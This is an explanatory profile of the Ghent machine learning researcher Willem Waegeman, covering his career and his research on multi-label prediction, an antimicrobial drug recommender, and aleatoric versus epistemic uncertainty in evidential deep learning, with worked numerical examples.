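# Willem Waegeman: career and research on uncertainty in machine learning

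## Who is Willem Waegeman, and what is his role at Ghent University?

Willem Waegeman is a professor at Ghent University in Belgium, where he leads BioML, a research group that develops machine learning methods for the life sciences. His more general work concerns how to predict many things at once about the same case and how to express the uncertainty of a model's predictions. He is best known among researchers for *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (2021), a survey he wrote with the German computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier. It explains the difference between two sources of uncertainty and introduces the main methods for handling them. Before that, he worked with the Polish computer scientist Krzysztof Dembczyński on multi-label classification, where a model assigns several labels to one case.

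Suppose a phone app gives a 30 percent chance that tomorrow's 8:10 bus will be late. This is a probabilistic prediction, which gives each outcome a probability instead of answering yes or no. A loss function scores a prediction against the outcome, and lower scores are better. One common loss function squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for late, 0 for on time), so the app's forecast scores 0.09 if the bus is on time and 0.49 if it is late. Some of the uncertainty comes from things like red lights and slow passengers. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the outcome that more training data does not remove. But if the line opened last week, the app has had only five mornings to learn from, and the 30 percent may be badly off. This is epistemic uncertainty, the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can in principle reduce.

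The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information the model receives. In 2023 Waegeman taught a tutorial in Turin with Hüllermeier and Viktor Bengs, a statistician then at LMU Munich and a frequent co-author of both. Its outline, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Statistics and Machine Learning*, lists a lack of informative features among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. An app with no data on roadworks will treat the delays they cause as random, however many mornings it records. With that data, it could predict some of those delays.

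### Education and thesis

Waegeman received a master's degree in computer science in 2004 and joined Ghent University that August. He worked in the SYSTeMS group, part of a department of electrical engineering and automation. He defended his doctorate in engineering on 14 October 2008. His supervisors were Luc Boullart, from the same department, and Bernard De Baets, an applied mathematician on the bioscience side of the university.

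The thesis is on preference learning, a branch of machine learning in which models learn to put things in order. Waegeman's summary of it, *Learning to rank* (2009), lists new measures of how well such models perform and efficient algorithms to compute and optimise those measures. He used tools from graph theory and ROC analysis.

ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic. If a medical test gives every patient a score, a doctor has to pick a threshold above which a patient counts as ill. For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of ill patients the test catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly counts as ill. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn ill patient scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

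This works for two classes. Many real labels come in more than two, with an order among them: star ratings for films, say, or quality grades from "very bad" to "very good". Statisticians call the task of predicting them ordinal regression. Waegeman, De Baets and Boullart (2008), in *ROC analysis in ordinal regression learning*, extended the area under the curve to this setting by replacing the pair of patients with a sequence that has one object from each class. For *r* ordered classes and a scoring function *f*, their measure is

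U(*f*) = P( *f*(X₁) < *f*(X₂) < … < *f*(X_r) ),

where X₁ is a random object from the lowest class, X₂ one from the next class up, and so on. To estimate it from data, one counts. Ten poor, ten fair and ten good products form 1,000 possible triples, and a model that puts 600 of them in the right order scores 0.6. The paper contains a proof that this count equals the volume under an *r*-dimensional ROC surface, whose axes are the shares of each class that the model classifies correctly.

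A random ranking orders *r* objects correctly with probability 1/*r*!, which is one in six for three classes and one in 120 for five. Measures that compare objects two at a time give 0.5 under random ranking, whatever the number of classes. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a pairwise measure but respectable on the volume measure with five classes. Pairwise measures take less computation, and Waegeman and colleagues treated them as approximations of the volume measure, though they behave differently.

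Counting errors can be misleading because the interesting classes in applications are often the extreme ones (the most relevant documents, the worst products), and those classes are often small. If 95 products in 100 are fine, a model that calls everything fine has an error rate of only 5 percent but finds none of the five bad products. In tests on synthetic and real data, the three found that models trained to minimise the error rate, or a loss from preference learning, did not necessarily rank the data well. Training improves a model's performance on its loss function, which may not measure what the user needs. Waegeman returned to this mismatch repeatedly in his later work, first in problems with many labels and then in research on uncertainty.

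### Posts and departments

On 1 December 2008, seven weeks after the defence, Waegeman moved to De Baets's department. In *Willem Waegeman*, a short biography on a website for recorded lectures, he introduced himself as a postdoctoral fellow of the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), the region's main public funder of fundamental research. He wrote that many of his papers were on preference learning and that he had borrowed from decision theory, statistics, fuzzy set theory and graph theory. As a fellow he made research visits to Hüllermeier, then in Marburg, and to Tapio Salakoski in Turku, Finland. Hüllermeier has since moved to Paderborn and then to Munich, and he and Waegeman still publish together.

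Waegeman then left for industry, as lead data scientist at the start-up NGDATA, and has been a professor at Ghent since November 2013. The dates of the NGDATA job are hard to establish. The entry *Willem Waegeman* on the Flemish government's research portal lists him in Ghent departments continuously from August 2004 to the present. He may have kept an affiliation while he worked at the company, or the entry may omit the gap. The portal can't be used to check the date of his professorship, because it records department membership and not rank.

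Department names can also cause minor confusion, because the portal lists his early years under the names of later, reorganised departments, while his papers from the time give the older names.

| Period on the portal | Department name on the portal | Name he used at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 – November 2008 | Electromechanical, Systems and Metal Engineering | Electrical Energy, Systems and Automation |
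| December 2008 – December 2017 | Mathematical Modelling, Statistics and Bio-informatics | Applied Mathematics, Biometrics and Process Control, at least in the early years |
| Since January 2018 | Data Analysis and Mathematical Modelling | The same |

Even the 2021 survey lists his address as Mathematical Modelling, Statistics and Bioinformatics, a department that had closed more than three years before. Despite the five department names, he has made only one real move, from engineering to the life sciences in December 2008. His present department belongs to the Faculty of Bioscience Engineering, according to the portal's page *Department of Data analysis and mathematical modelling*. A newer Dutch copy of that page, *Vakgroep Data-analyse en wiskundige modellering*, lists 107 current researchers, with projects on dengue forecasting, pig farming and jellyfish blooms.

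Waegeman's title is "prof. dr.", but his exact grade is less certain because Flemish universities use that title for every grade of professor. The title appears in BioML Lab's *Lab News* and on the title page of *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, 2025), a Munich doctoral thesis for which he was third examiner in November 2025.

### KERMIT and BioML

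Waegeman is associated with two research groups that are easily confused. His older association is with KERMIT, which stands for Knowledge Extraction, Representation and Management by means of Intelligent Techniques (Stock, 2025, *KERMIT group structure 2025*). This research unit in the same department applies mathematics and computation to biotechnology, plant breeding, food technology and similar fields. De Baets led it for years, and Waegeman belonged to it as a postdoctoral fellow.

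Waegeman has his own group, BioML. BioML Lab's *Machine Learning for Life Sciences* describes it as a research group of Ghent University and does not mention KERMIT, so the two are probably best thought of as separate groups. It is unclear whether Waegeman is also still formally a member of KERMIT. The groups have close ties, as De Baets has co-supervised several of BioML's doctoral students, and Michiel Stock, a former BioML member, now runs KERMIT with De Baets. According to his page *About*, Stock did his doctorate at Ghent from 2012 to 2017, on learning about pairs of objects, and became an assistant professor there in 2024.

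BioML's page *Research* lists four lines of work: uncertainty and probabilistic models, multi-target prediction (learning to predict several outputs for the same case), sequence and time series models, and applications in the life sciences. Waegeman's invited lectures are most often about multi-target prediction, according to the same page, although he became known for the uncertainty survey. The group's work on uncertainty began with the narrower question of how to make the best decision from a model's probabilities, and only later included aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

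### Doctoral students and funding

The *Team* page of Waegeman's group lists four current members besides him: Semih Kurt, Mira Jürgens, Natan Tourné and Sebastián Jiménez. Jürgens and Jiménez both study whether popular methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Jürgens presented a paper on one family of these methods at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2024. In *Are Ensembles and BNN faithfully representing epistemic uncertainty?*, Waegeman (2025) announced work by Jiménez on two others: ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, and Bayesian neural networks, which put probability distributions on a network's weights. Tourné has published with Waegeman on predicting where proteins that regulate genes bind to DNA.

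Eleven people are listed as former members, and their theses range from pure methodology to fieldwork. Thomas Mortier, whom Waegeman supervised with Dembczyński, defended a thesis in June 2023 on set-valued prediction, in which a classifier returns several classes when it cannot reliably single out one. Nicolas Dewolf, supervised by Waegeman and De Baets, followed in April 2024 with a comparison of conformal prediction methods, which output a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance. Gaetan De Waele finished in 2025 with a thesis on training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on biological data. De Waele's *CV* includes a paper with Waegeman on a system that recommends antimicrobial drugs from mass spectrometry measurements. De Waele has since moved to the University of Antwerp.

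In one of the group's projects, Mortier, Waegeman and other researchers developed a method to check whether wood comes from where its seller claims. It combines statistics with Gaussian processes, which are models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. BioML Lab reports that the method, published in *Nature Plants*, was pivotal in a Belgian investigation into imports of Russian wood panels after the invasion of Ukraine.

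Waegeman's group hosted the Workshop on Uncertainty in Machine Learning in Ghent in February 2023. The workshop first took place in 2015 and has been held every year since the Ghent edition, according to *WUML 2026* (Kull, 2025), the invitation to the February 2026 meeting in Tartu, Estonia. In January 2025, Waegeman taught the basics of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on the opening day of a deep learning conference in Norway, as he described on his group's website in *A tutorial in aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in statistics and machine learning* (Waegeman, 2025).

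Judging by the projects on the research portal, most of Waegeman's funding has been for research on biology and the environment, including bacterial biofilms, aquaculture, enzyme evolution and past climate extremes. Two grants are for research on methods. The Special Research Fund (BOF), which funds research within Flemish universities, has supported "Uncertainty in machine learning" since 1 January 2024. It also funded an earlier project, from February 2015 to November 2019, whose Dutch title in a second version of the portal entry, *Willem Waegeman*, translates as "A general theory for the use of dependencies in multi-target prediction problems".

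## What did he contribute to predicting many things at once?

The "dependencies" in the title of that 2015 project are statistical links between the answers a model must give about one case. For example, a photo that shows a dog also shows an animal. Waegeman began publishing on such dependencies in 2010 with Krzysztof Dembczyński and Eyke Hüllermeier. Their main result was that the right way to use these links depends on how the user scores mistakes. Waegeman later extended this work from labels to any problem with several targets, and his group now applies the methods to hospital and laboratory data.

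### The collaboration with Dembczyński and Hüllermeier

Dembczyński, from Poznań University of Technology, started the joint work as a postdoctoral researcher in Marburg. Hüllermeier was a professor there from 2007 to 2014, according to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, and Waegeman was a visitor. ML Anthology's publication list, *Waegeman, Willem*, begins in 2010 and includes a conference paper from that year by the three of them and Weiwei Cheng, also of Marburg. The same four wrote another early paper, *On Label Dependence in Multi-Label Classification*, which lists both Marburg and Poznań as Dembczyński's address.

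Hüllermeier now heads the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Munich, according to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. Dembczyński describes himself as an assistant professor in Poznań on his page, *Krzysztof Dembczyński*, but its newest entry dates from 2019, so his present post is less certain. Marek Wydmuch writes in his CV that Dembczyński supervised his doctoral studies in Poznań from 2017 to 2023. Dembczyński's research has moved towards "extreme" classification, with hundreds of thousands of possible labels.

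### The best prediction depends on the loss

In multi-label classification, a photo may be tagged "beach", "sunset", both or neither. The simplest method, binary relevance, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. Around 2010 most researchers thought this wasteful because it ignores the links between labels. Many of them published methods that used those links and reported better average results across several performance measures.

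In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (2012), Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues objected that these averages explain very little. Each loss function has its own best prediction, so a method can look good simply because it suits the measure. The paper combines material from three 2010 papers, and the magazine *ACM Computing Reviews* listed it among the notable articles of 2012.

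Suppose a model has to decide whether two labels, "animal" and "dog", apply to a blurry photo, and writes its answer as a pair of digits, with 1 for yes. It gives a 40 percent probability to no animal (0,0), 25 percent to an animal that isn't a dog (1,0) and 35 percent to a dog (1,1). A dog that isn't an animal (0,1) has probability zero. Assume these probabilities are exactly right, so that nothing is left to learn, but the model still has to give one answer.

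Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong. To minimise it, one can treat each label separately and say yes whenever its probability exceeds one half. "Animal" has probability 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 and "dog" has 0.35, so the best answer is (1,0). The subset 0/1 loss counts any error as a complete failure, and its best answer is the most probable combination, (0,0). The F-measure, on which higher is better, rewards overlap between the predicted labels and the true ones:

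F = 2 × (labels both predicted and true) / (labels predicted + labels true).

F counts as 1 when both sets are empty. If the model predicts (1,1) and the true labels are (1,0), F is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or two thirds. The expected F for predicting (1,1) is therefore 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.517, the highest of any prediction.

| Answer | Expected Hamming loss | Expected subset 0/1 loss | Expected F-measure |
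|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) no animal | 0.475 | **0.60** | 0.400 |
| (1,0) animal, not a dog | **0.375** | 0.75 | 0.483 |
| (1,1) dog | 0.525 | 0.65 | **0.517** |

So one set of correct probabilities gives three different best answers. The Hamming answer is also the least likely of the three situations, which is odd if the goal is a believable description of the photo but reasonable if each wrong label carries a penalty.

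Dembczyński and colleagues measured the harm of choosing the wrong loss by regret, the extra expected loss of a prediction over the best possible one. In the photo example, the best answer for Hamming loss has a regret of 0.15 on the subset loss. In the worst case, this regret approaches 0.5. The best answer for the subset loss can have a regret on Hamming loss of up to (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 2) for *m* labels, which is two thirds for ten labels. But the two losses have the same best answer if the labels are independent given the case's features, or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least one half. A researcher could therefore test a method on both losses with clean data and not notice that they differ.

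The word "dependence" also has two meanings. Labels are marginally dependent if they tend to occur together across the whole dataset, as "animal" and "dog" do. They are conditionally dependent if one still carries information about the other once the input is known. Neither implies the other. Suppose each of two labels is equally likely to be present or absent in any photo, but they always agree in daytime photos and always disagree in night photos. If half the photos are from the daytime, the labels look independent overall, although either one determines the other once the time of day is known.

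Using marginal dependence between labels can improve predictions even under Hamming loss, because similar labels can share training data. This helps most when data are scarce. Conditional dependence matters for losses such as subset 0/1, where the best prediction is the most likely combination of labels.

Tests on real data mostly fit the theory. On a dataset of yeast genes with 14 possible functions, binary relevance had a Hamming loss of 0.198 and a subset loss of 0.841. Label powerset, which treats every combination of labels as its own class, had a worse Hamming loss (0.210) but a much better subset loss (0.751). The Hamming gap is only about twice the standard error of either figure, so the subset result is firmer. The methods showed a similar trade-off on a dataset of songs labelled by mood. But on outdoor scenes and medical texts, the best methods did well on both losses.

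The experiments also showed how earlier comparisons could mislead. Label powerset sometimes beat binary relevance even on Hamming loss, where it should have no advantage. Using artificial data that no straight line could separate, the four authors found a cause unrelated to label dependence. Their linear learner could draw curved boundaries in its multi-class version but not in the version for single labels. Once they gave binary relevance a more flexible learner, it solved the problem too.

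Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues later addressed the same question without Waegeman in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020), focusing on the loss function.

### Maximising the F-measure exactly

The F-measure is popular where most labels are absent from most cases, because a model that predicts no labels scores zero whenever a case has any. It is much harder to optimise than Hamming loss, under which each label is a separate decision. Under the F-measure, the value of adding a label depends on how many others the model has predicted and how many are true. With 20 labels, a naive search would compare each of about a million possible predictions with about a million possible truths.

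Earlier algorithms avoided the search by assuming that labels are independent, in which case the best answer is the few most probable labels or none. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* that this can fail when labels are dependent. In their example, four labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If exactly one label is always true, the best answer is the first label alone. But the probabilities are the same if half of all cases have no label and the rest have two, and then the best answer is no label. An algorithm given only the four separate probabilities can't distinguish these situations. The worst-case regret of assuming independence approaches 1, the maximum, as the number of labels grows.

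Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, in *An Exact Algorithm for F-Measure Maximization*, presented a solution at the NeurIPS conference in 2011. It needs no assumption about how labels depend on each other. The trick is to fix the number of predicted labels, *k*, in advance. If *s* labels are true, the denominator of the F-measure is simply *s* + *k*, and the expected score becomes a sum with one term for each predicted label. The term for label *i* is

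Δ(*i*,*k*) = Σ 2 P(label *i* is true and *s* labels are true in total) / (*s* + *k*), summed over *s* = 1, …, *m*.

For each *k* from 1 to *m*, the algorithm picks the *k* labels with the largest terms and records their sum. It then compares these *m* candidates with the empty answer, whose expected score is the probability that no label is true, and returns the best.

In the photo example, for *k* = 1 the term for "animal" is 2 × 0.25/2 + 2 × 0.35/3 = 0.483, and the term for "dog" is 0.233, so the best single label is "animal". For *k* = 2 the terms are 0.342 and 0.175, which add up to 0.517. The empty answer scores 0.40. The algorithm therefore returns both labels, as in the table.

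The inputs are the *m*² probabilities in the formula plus the probability of no labels, which makes 401 numbers for 20 labels instead of about a million. The running time grows with the square of the number of labels if the terms Δ are already available, and with the cube if the algorithm has to compute them from the probabilities by ordinary matrix multiplication. Maximising the F-measure requires knowing how likely each label is in cases with one true label, with two, and so on, but not which labels tend to occur together.

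The drawback of the exact algorithm is that it must estimate *m*² + 1 numbers from data for *m* labels, while methods that assume independence need only *m*. In simulations with 25 strongly dependent labels, the exact algorithm clearly performed better. On real data, Waegeman and colleagues found no clear winner, and how much exact optimisation helped depended on the data and on how the model estimated its probabilities. For the Enron dataset, with 53 labels, they first trained a probabilistic classifier chain, which predicts labels one after another and feeds each into the next prediction. Deciding label by label gave an F-measure of 52.6 percent, the method that assumes independence gave 58.5 and the exact one 59.1. When they instead estimated the probabilities from the ten most similar training cases, the independence method scored higher, with 47.5 against 44.4. When they used regression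 models to estimate the probabilities directly, the exact method scored 61.0 on Enron and the independence method 56.9, but the two were less than half a point apart on the three other datasets they tested.

In the 2011 experiments on Enron, the exact algorithm took 195 seconds, while an older method that assumed independence took almost two hours and reached practically the same score. Other researchers soon found a faster version of the older approach. The team also finished second among more than 100 participants in a 2012 competition on assigning topics to biomedical articles. They used a blend of several methods, and entries were scored by the F-measure. In the same year, Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier won a best paper award at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence for an analysis of classifier chains.

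### From labels to pairs

Besides labels, a model may have to predict several numbers for each case, or how strongly each of a thousand molecules binds to each of a hundred proteins. Researchers in different subfields had developed methods for such problems under separate names, though the mathematics was often similar. *Multi-target prediction* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2018) placed seven of these subfields in one framework, including multi-label classification, multi-task learning and matrix completion. The journal version appeared in 2019.

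One can picture the framework as a table with a row for each case, a column for each target and a score in each cell. In multi-label classification, the scores are 0 or 1. In a film recommender, the rows are viewers, the columns are films, and most cells are empty. The choice of method depends on where the cell to be filled lies. That cell may be in a known row and a known column, a new row, a new column, or a row and a column that are both new. In the doctoral thesis *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), Nicolas Dewolf points out that a new row and a new column are formally the same problem, because cases and targets can swap roles.

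Binary relevance cannot make predictions for a new column because it has no classifier for a label that was absent from the training data. A model can predict a new target only if it has a description of that target, such as the chemical structure of a new drug. Two-branch neural networks use such descriptions. One branch turns the case into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for the target. The network then combines the two embeddings into a score. Waegeman published an introduction to this design for non-specialists in 2022 with Dimitrios Iliadis and Bernard De Baets, and the CSAuthors bibliography *Willem Waegeman* lists a 2023 software package for it, DeepMTP.

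### Choosing an antibiotic from a mass spectrum

Hospital laboratories routinely identify bacteria with MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, which turns a sample into a pattern of peaks called a spectrum. To learn which drugs will work, they usually have to grow the bacteria further and test them, which takes time. In *An antimicrobial drug recommender system* (2024), De Waele, Menschaert and Waegeman tried to predict drug resistance from the spectrum the laboratory already has. They used a public database with 765,048 resistance measurements for 55,773 spectra and 74 drugs, from four hospitals.

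Each case is a spectrum and each target is a drug. One branch of the network compresses 6,000 numbers from the spectrum into 64. The other produces 64 numbers for the drug. In the best version, it computes them from a "fingerprint" that records which small chemical structures the molecule contains. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, divides by the square root of 64 and converts the result into a probability of resistance. It can use these probabilities to rank all the drugs for one patient. The researchers trained the network on data from University Hospital Basel from before 2018 and used spectra from 2018 for validation and testing, so they evaluated the model on newer strains.

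They compared it with separate classifiers for the 200 most common species-drug pairs. They also built a simulated expert, which is given the species and looks up how often that species resisted each drug in the training data.

| Method | Top-ranked drug works | Ranking drugs for one patient (area under the curve) | Ranking samples for one species and drug (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
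| Two-branch network for each species | 98.3% | 0.901 | 0.638 |
| One two-branch network for all species | 97.5% | 0.894 | 0.652 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 94.3% | 0.868 | 0.720 |
| Simulated expert | 97.4% | 0.868 | 0.500 |

Again, which method is better depends on the measure. The two-branch networks are better at choosing a drug for a patient, while the separate classifiers are better at telling resistant from susceptible samples of one species. De Waele and colleagues argue that doctors face the first problem, which seems right. The practical gain is still modest, because the simulated expert already picks a working drug 97.4 percent of the time using the spectrum only to identify the species. The best network adds about one percentage point, and the comparison involved no real doctors.

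The results also showed a limit to learning everything together, since networks trained on one species did better than the network trained on all of them. What the model learned from one species was therefore of little help with another. The general network remains useful for rare or unidentified species. It also transferred fairly well to the other three hospitals. After fine-tuning on at most 1,000 local spectra, it generally did better than a network trained from scratch on the same spectra.

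Careless use of such a system could do harm. Broad-spectrum antibiotics usually work, so the network may recommend them too often and encourage the resistance it is meant to fight. The authors suggest lowering the scores of undesirable drugs or leaving them out of the training data. The network also does not take into account a patient's age, medical history or other medication, and it will lose accuracy as bacteria evolve unless someone keeps updating it.

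### Timber and later biological work

The group's 2024 timber method checks the origin the seller has named, so it doesn't have to rank many candidates as the drug recommender does. More recent papers continue the work on spectra and on pairs. In 2025 Waegeman and his co-authors published Maldi Transformers, networks that first learn from mass spectra in general and then adapt to a particular prediction task. Other papers from that year concern drug–target interaction, predicting whether a molecule will act on a protein. One transfers knowledge from "activity cliffs", pairs of very similar molecules with very different effects. Another uses conformal prediction to provide a measure of uncertainty with each predicted interaction.

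## Can a model be trained to report its own ignorance?

The photo example assumed that the model's probabilities were exactly right. In practice a model estimates them from limited data, and some estimates are much better than others. Waegeman and Hüllermeier have asked whether a model can also indicate how far to trust each estimate. The most direct method is to train a network to output its own uncertainty by minimising a loss, but they are largely critical of it.

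### What a single probability leaves out

Their survey, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2019, uses a coin to show the problem. Suppose one person knows that the coin is fair, while another knows nothing about it and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, the second person by averaging over all the possible biases. But after ten heads in a row, the first would still say one half and the second would say 11/12. The original forecast alone doesn't show which of them made it.

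The source of the uncertainty matters to someone who can wait, decline to answer or collect more data, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once.

How much of the uncertainty is epistemic also depends on the model class, the set of rules the learner can choose from. In one of the survey's examples, the learner must find a rectangle that contains all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. If the sides must be horizontal and vertical, every rectangle that fits the data gives the same answer for two of three new points. When tilted rectangles are also allowed, the answer for each of the three points depends on which fitting rectangle is chosen. The data haven't changed, but the learner is less certain because its assumptions are weaker. Deep neural networks are an extreme case, since they can represent almost any rule and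 so need a lot of data to single one out.

### Second-order predictors

A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it becomes narrower as *a* + *b* grows. Beta(1,1) spreads its weight evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, as the ignorant person did with the coin. Beta(500,500) puts almost all its weight close to one half. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two classes.

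Evidential deep learning trains a single neural network to output such parameters for each case by minimising a loss. The parameters act as imaginary observations, or "evidence". The main attraction is speed, because the method needs only one network and one calculation per case, whereas Bayesian methods and ensembles usually need several.

Viktor Bengs examined these methods with Waegeman and Hüllermeier. At the time he had a fixed-term academic post at Hüllermeier's chair, listed on LMU Munich's page *Dr. Viktor Bengs*. On his homepage, Bengs now describes himself as a data scientist at an AI research group of the German state of Hesse and a research scientist at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

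*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, NeurIPS 2022) starts from how ordinary probabilistic models learn. Their training data contain outcomes but no probabilities. They can still learn the probabilities if the loss is a proper scoring rule such as squared loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. A second-order prediction is a distribution over probabilities, and its spread is supposed to describe how much the learner knows. There is no true distribution to recover, because each case has only one true probability, and the outcomes don't contain examples of the learner's knowledge.

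The three set two minimum requirements. The reported uncertainty should shrink on average as the sample grows, and the forecast should converge to the true probability with unlimited data.

### Why the loss favours certainty

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. One forecast puts all its weight on 0.7, and another puts half on 0.5 and half on 0.9, so both have a mean of 0.7. Two methods are common for scoring these forecasts with squared loss. The "outer" method calculates the loss for each probability in the forecast and averages the results. The "inner" method averages the probabilities first and calculates a single loss.

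| Forecast | Outer: loss averaged over the forecast | Inner: loss applied to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half on 0.5, half on 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², the loss that remains even with perfect knowledge. Both 0.5 and 0.9 have an expected loss of 0.25, and so does their average. In general, for a true probability *p*,

expected outer loss = *p*(1 − *p*) + (mean of forecast − *p*)² + variance of forecast.

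The last term penalises any spread, so a learner can always lower its loss by moving all the weight to the mean, no matter how many cases it has seen. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast with the lowest loss is complete certainty that the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time.

The first theorem of Bengs and colleagues extends this to every convex loss, including squared loss and log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome). For a convex loss, the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses, so concentrating a spread-out forecast on the single point at its average never increases the loss.

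The inner method rewards neither certainty nor an accurate report of uncertainty. Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) both have a mean of 0.7 and receive the same score on every outcome. Which one the network learns may depend on its random starting weights.

### The spread becomes a setting

Developers of evidential methods knew that the networks tended to become overconfident, and they added a regularisation term, a penalty that pulls the forecast towards a chosen distribution. With the uniform distribution as the target, the training objective for a forecast *Q* is

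average outer loss + λ × KL(*Q*, uniform).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *Q* is from the uniform distribution. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly which forecast minimises this objective for log loss with unlimited data. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is

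Beta(1 + *p*/λ, 1 + (1 − *p*)/λ).

The sample size doesn't appear in the formula. With *p* = 0.7, three values of λ give three different reports:

| λ | Best forecast | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

A Bayesian who starts from the uniform distribution and sees seven successes in ten trials also gets Beta(8,4). So a network trained with λ = 0.1 reports as much uncertainty as if it had been trained on ten relevant cases, even if it was trained on a million.

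One could lower λ as the dataset grows. For a single coin, setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would give the Bayesian answer. But a medical dataset may contain thousands of ordinary patients and three with a rare disease, and a single λ can't reflect both sample sizes. Bengs and colleagues also considered a shrinking λ, but objected that someone outside the learner would still control its uncertainty.

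They had claimed that the penalty leaves uncertainty that never disappears if λ is too large, and still leads to complete certainty if λ is too small. Shen and colleagues pointed out that both proofs mistakenly set the differential entropy of a single point to zero, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, a forecast concentrated on one point has an infinite penalty for any positive λ, so the second claim is false. The first claim holds for every positive λ, not just large ones.

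The simulations in the 2022 paper are also weaker evidence against the penalty than they seem. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best forecast fell from 9.6 with ten tosses to 3.2 with 100,000 (a uniform forecast scores just under 10), which is roughly how epistemic uncertainty should behave. The penalty in the paper applies to every training example, so the spread should not depend on the number of tosses. But the reported entropy was 8.19 both for λ = 1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 1,000, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty only once per dataset. The case against the penalty therefore depends mainly on the exact formula.

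### No loss function rewards honesty alone

The 2022 results concerned particular losses, so a better one might still have existed. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) took up that possibility at ICML in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They treated the learner's actual belief, *Q*, as the thing to report and asked whether any loss *L* makes the honest report the best one. If the learner reports *R* instead, its expected loss by its own lights is

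S(*R*, *Q*) = the average of *L*(*R*, *y*), where one draws a probability *p* from *Q* and then an outcome *y* from *p*.

A rule is proper if no report does better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Strictly proper rules are impossible here, as the two forecasts from the earlier example show. A learner certain of 0.7 and a learner that gives equal weight to 0.5 and 0.9 both expect the event with probability 0.7. The expected loss of a report depends on the learner's belief only through its mean, so any given report has the same expected loss for both learners, whatever the loss function. If "certain of 0.7" is the only best report for the first learner, it is also the only best report for the second, which would have to misstate its belief to minimize its expected loss.

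The formal theorems go further and show that a loss for classification can't even be proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is nearly continuous and is lower exactly when the report's mean gives the observed outcome a higher probability. The second is that the loss sometimes favours a report whose mean gives the outcome a lower probability, as a strong pull towards the uniform distribution can, and also meets a technical condition on the other classes. A parallel theorem covers the prediction of numbers and applies to deep evidential regression, a widely used method. Under a proper rule, the expected loss can't rise as a report moves towards the true belief, so the proofs construct cases where the expected loss rises.

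The first part of the classification theorem is too strong as printed. For yes-or-no outcomes, squared loss applied to the mean meets the theorem's condition, yet the honest report always ties for best, so the loss is proper but not strictly proper. The argument from the mean does support the paper's more cautious conclusion that there seems to be no strictly proper rule.

The result assumes that the loss compares a report with a single observed outcome. Shen and colleagues objected that this limits where it applies, since a network can learn a spread if it is given one to imitate. They trained several models on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the models' disagreement. This worked better than the standard evidential methods at spotting unfamiliar images, but training the extra models took more computation. The objection fits the explanation Bengs and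 colleagues gave for their result, that outcomes alone carry too little information. They suggested that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then influences the answer.

### Testing the methods against retrained models

The theorems describe ideal minimisers, but a real network may end training far from one. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) therefore compared trained networks with a reference standard. Jürgens, from Waegeman's group, wrote it with Bengs, Hüllermeier, Waegeman and Nis Meinert of the German Aerospace Center. Meinert had already criticised deep evidential regression.

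They judge second-order predictors against a reference distribution. To build it, one draws a fresh training set of the same size, trains an ordinary probabilistic model on it and records the model's prediction for a given case. After many repetitions, the spread of the predictions shows how much they depend on the training data. The formal definition counts only this source of variation, though a footnote adds that the training algorithm can contribute randomness. They don't present the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it changes with the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. They argue only that a second-order predictor built from the same components should come close to it.

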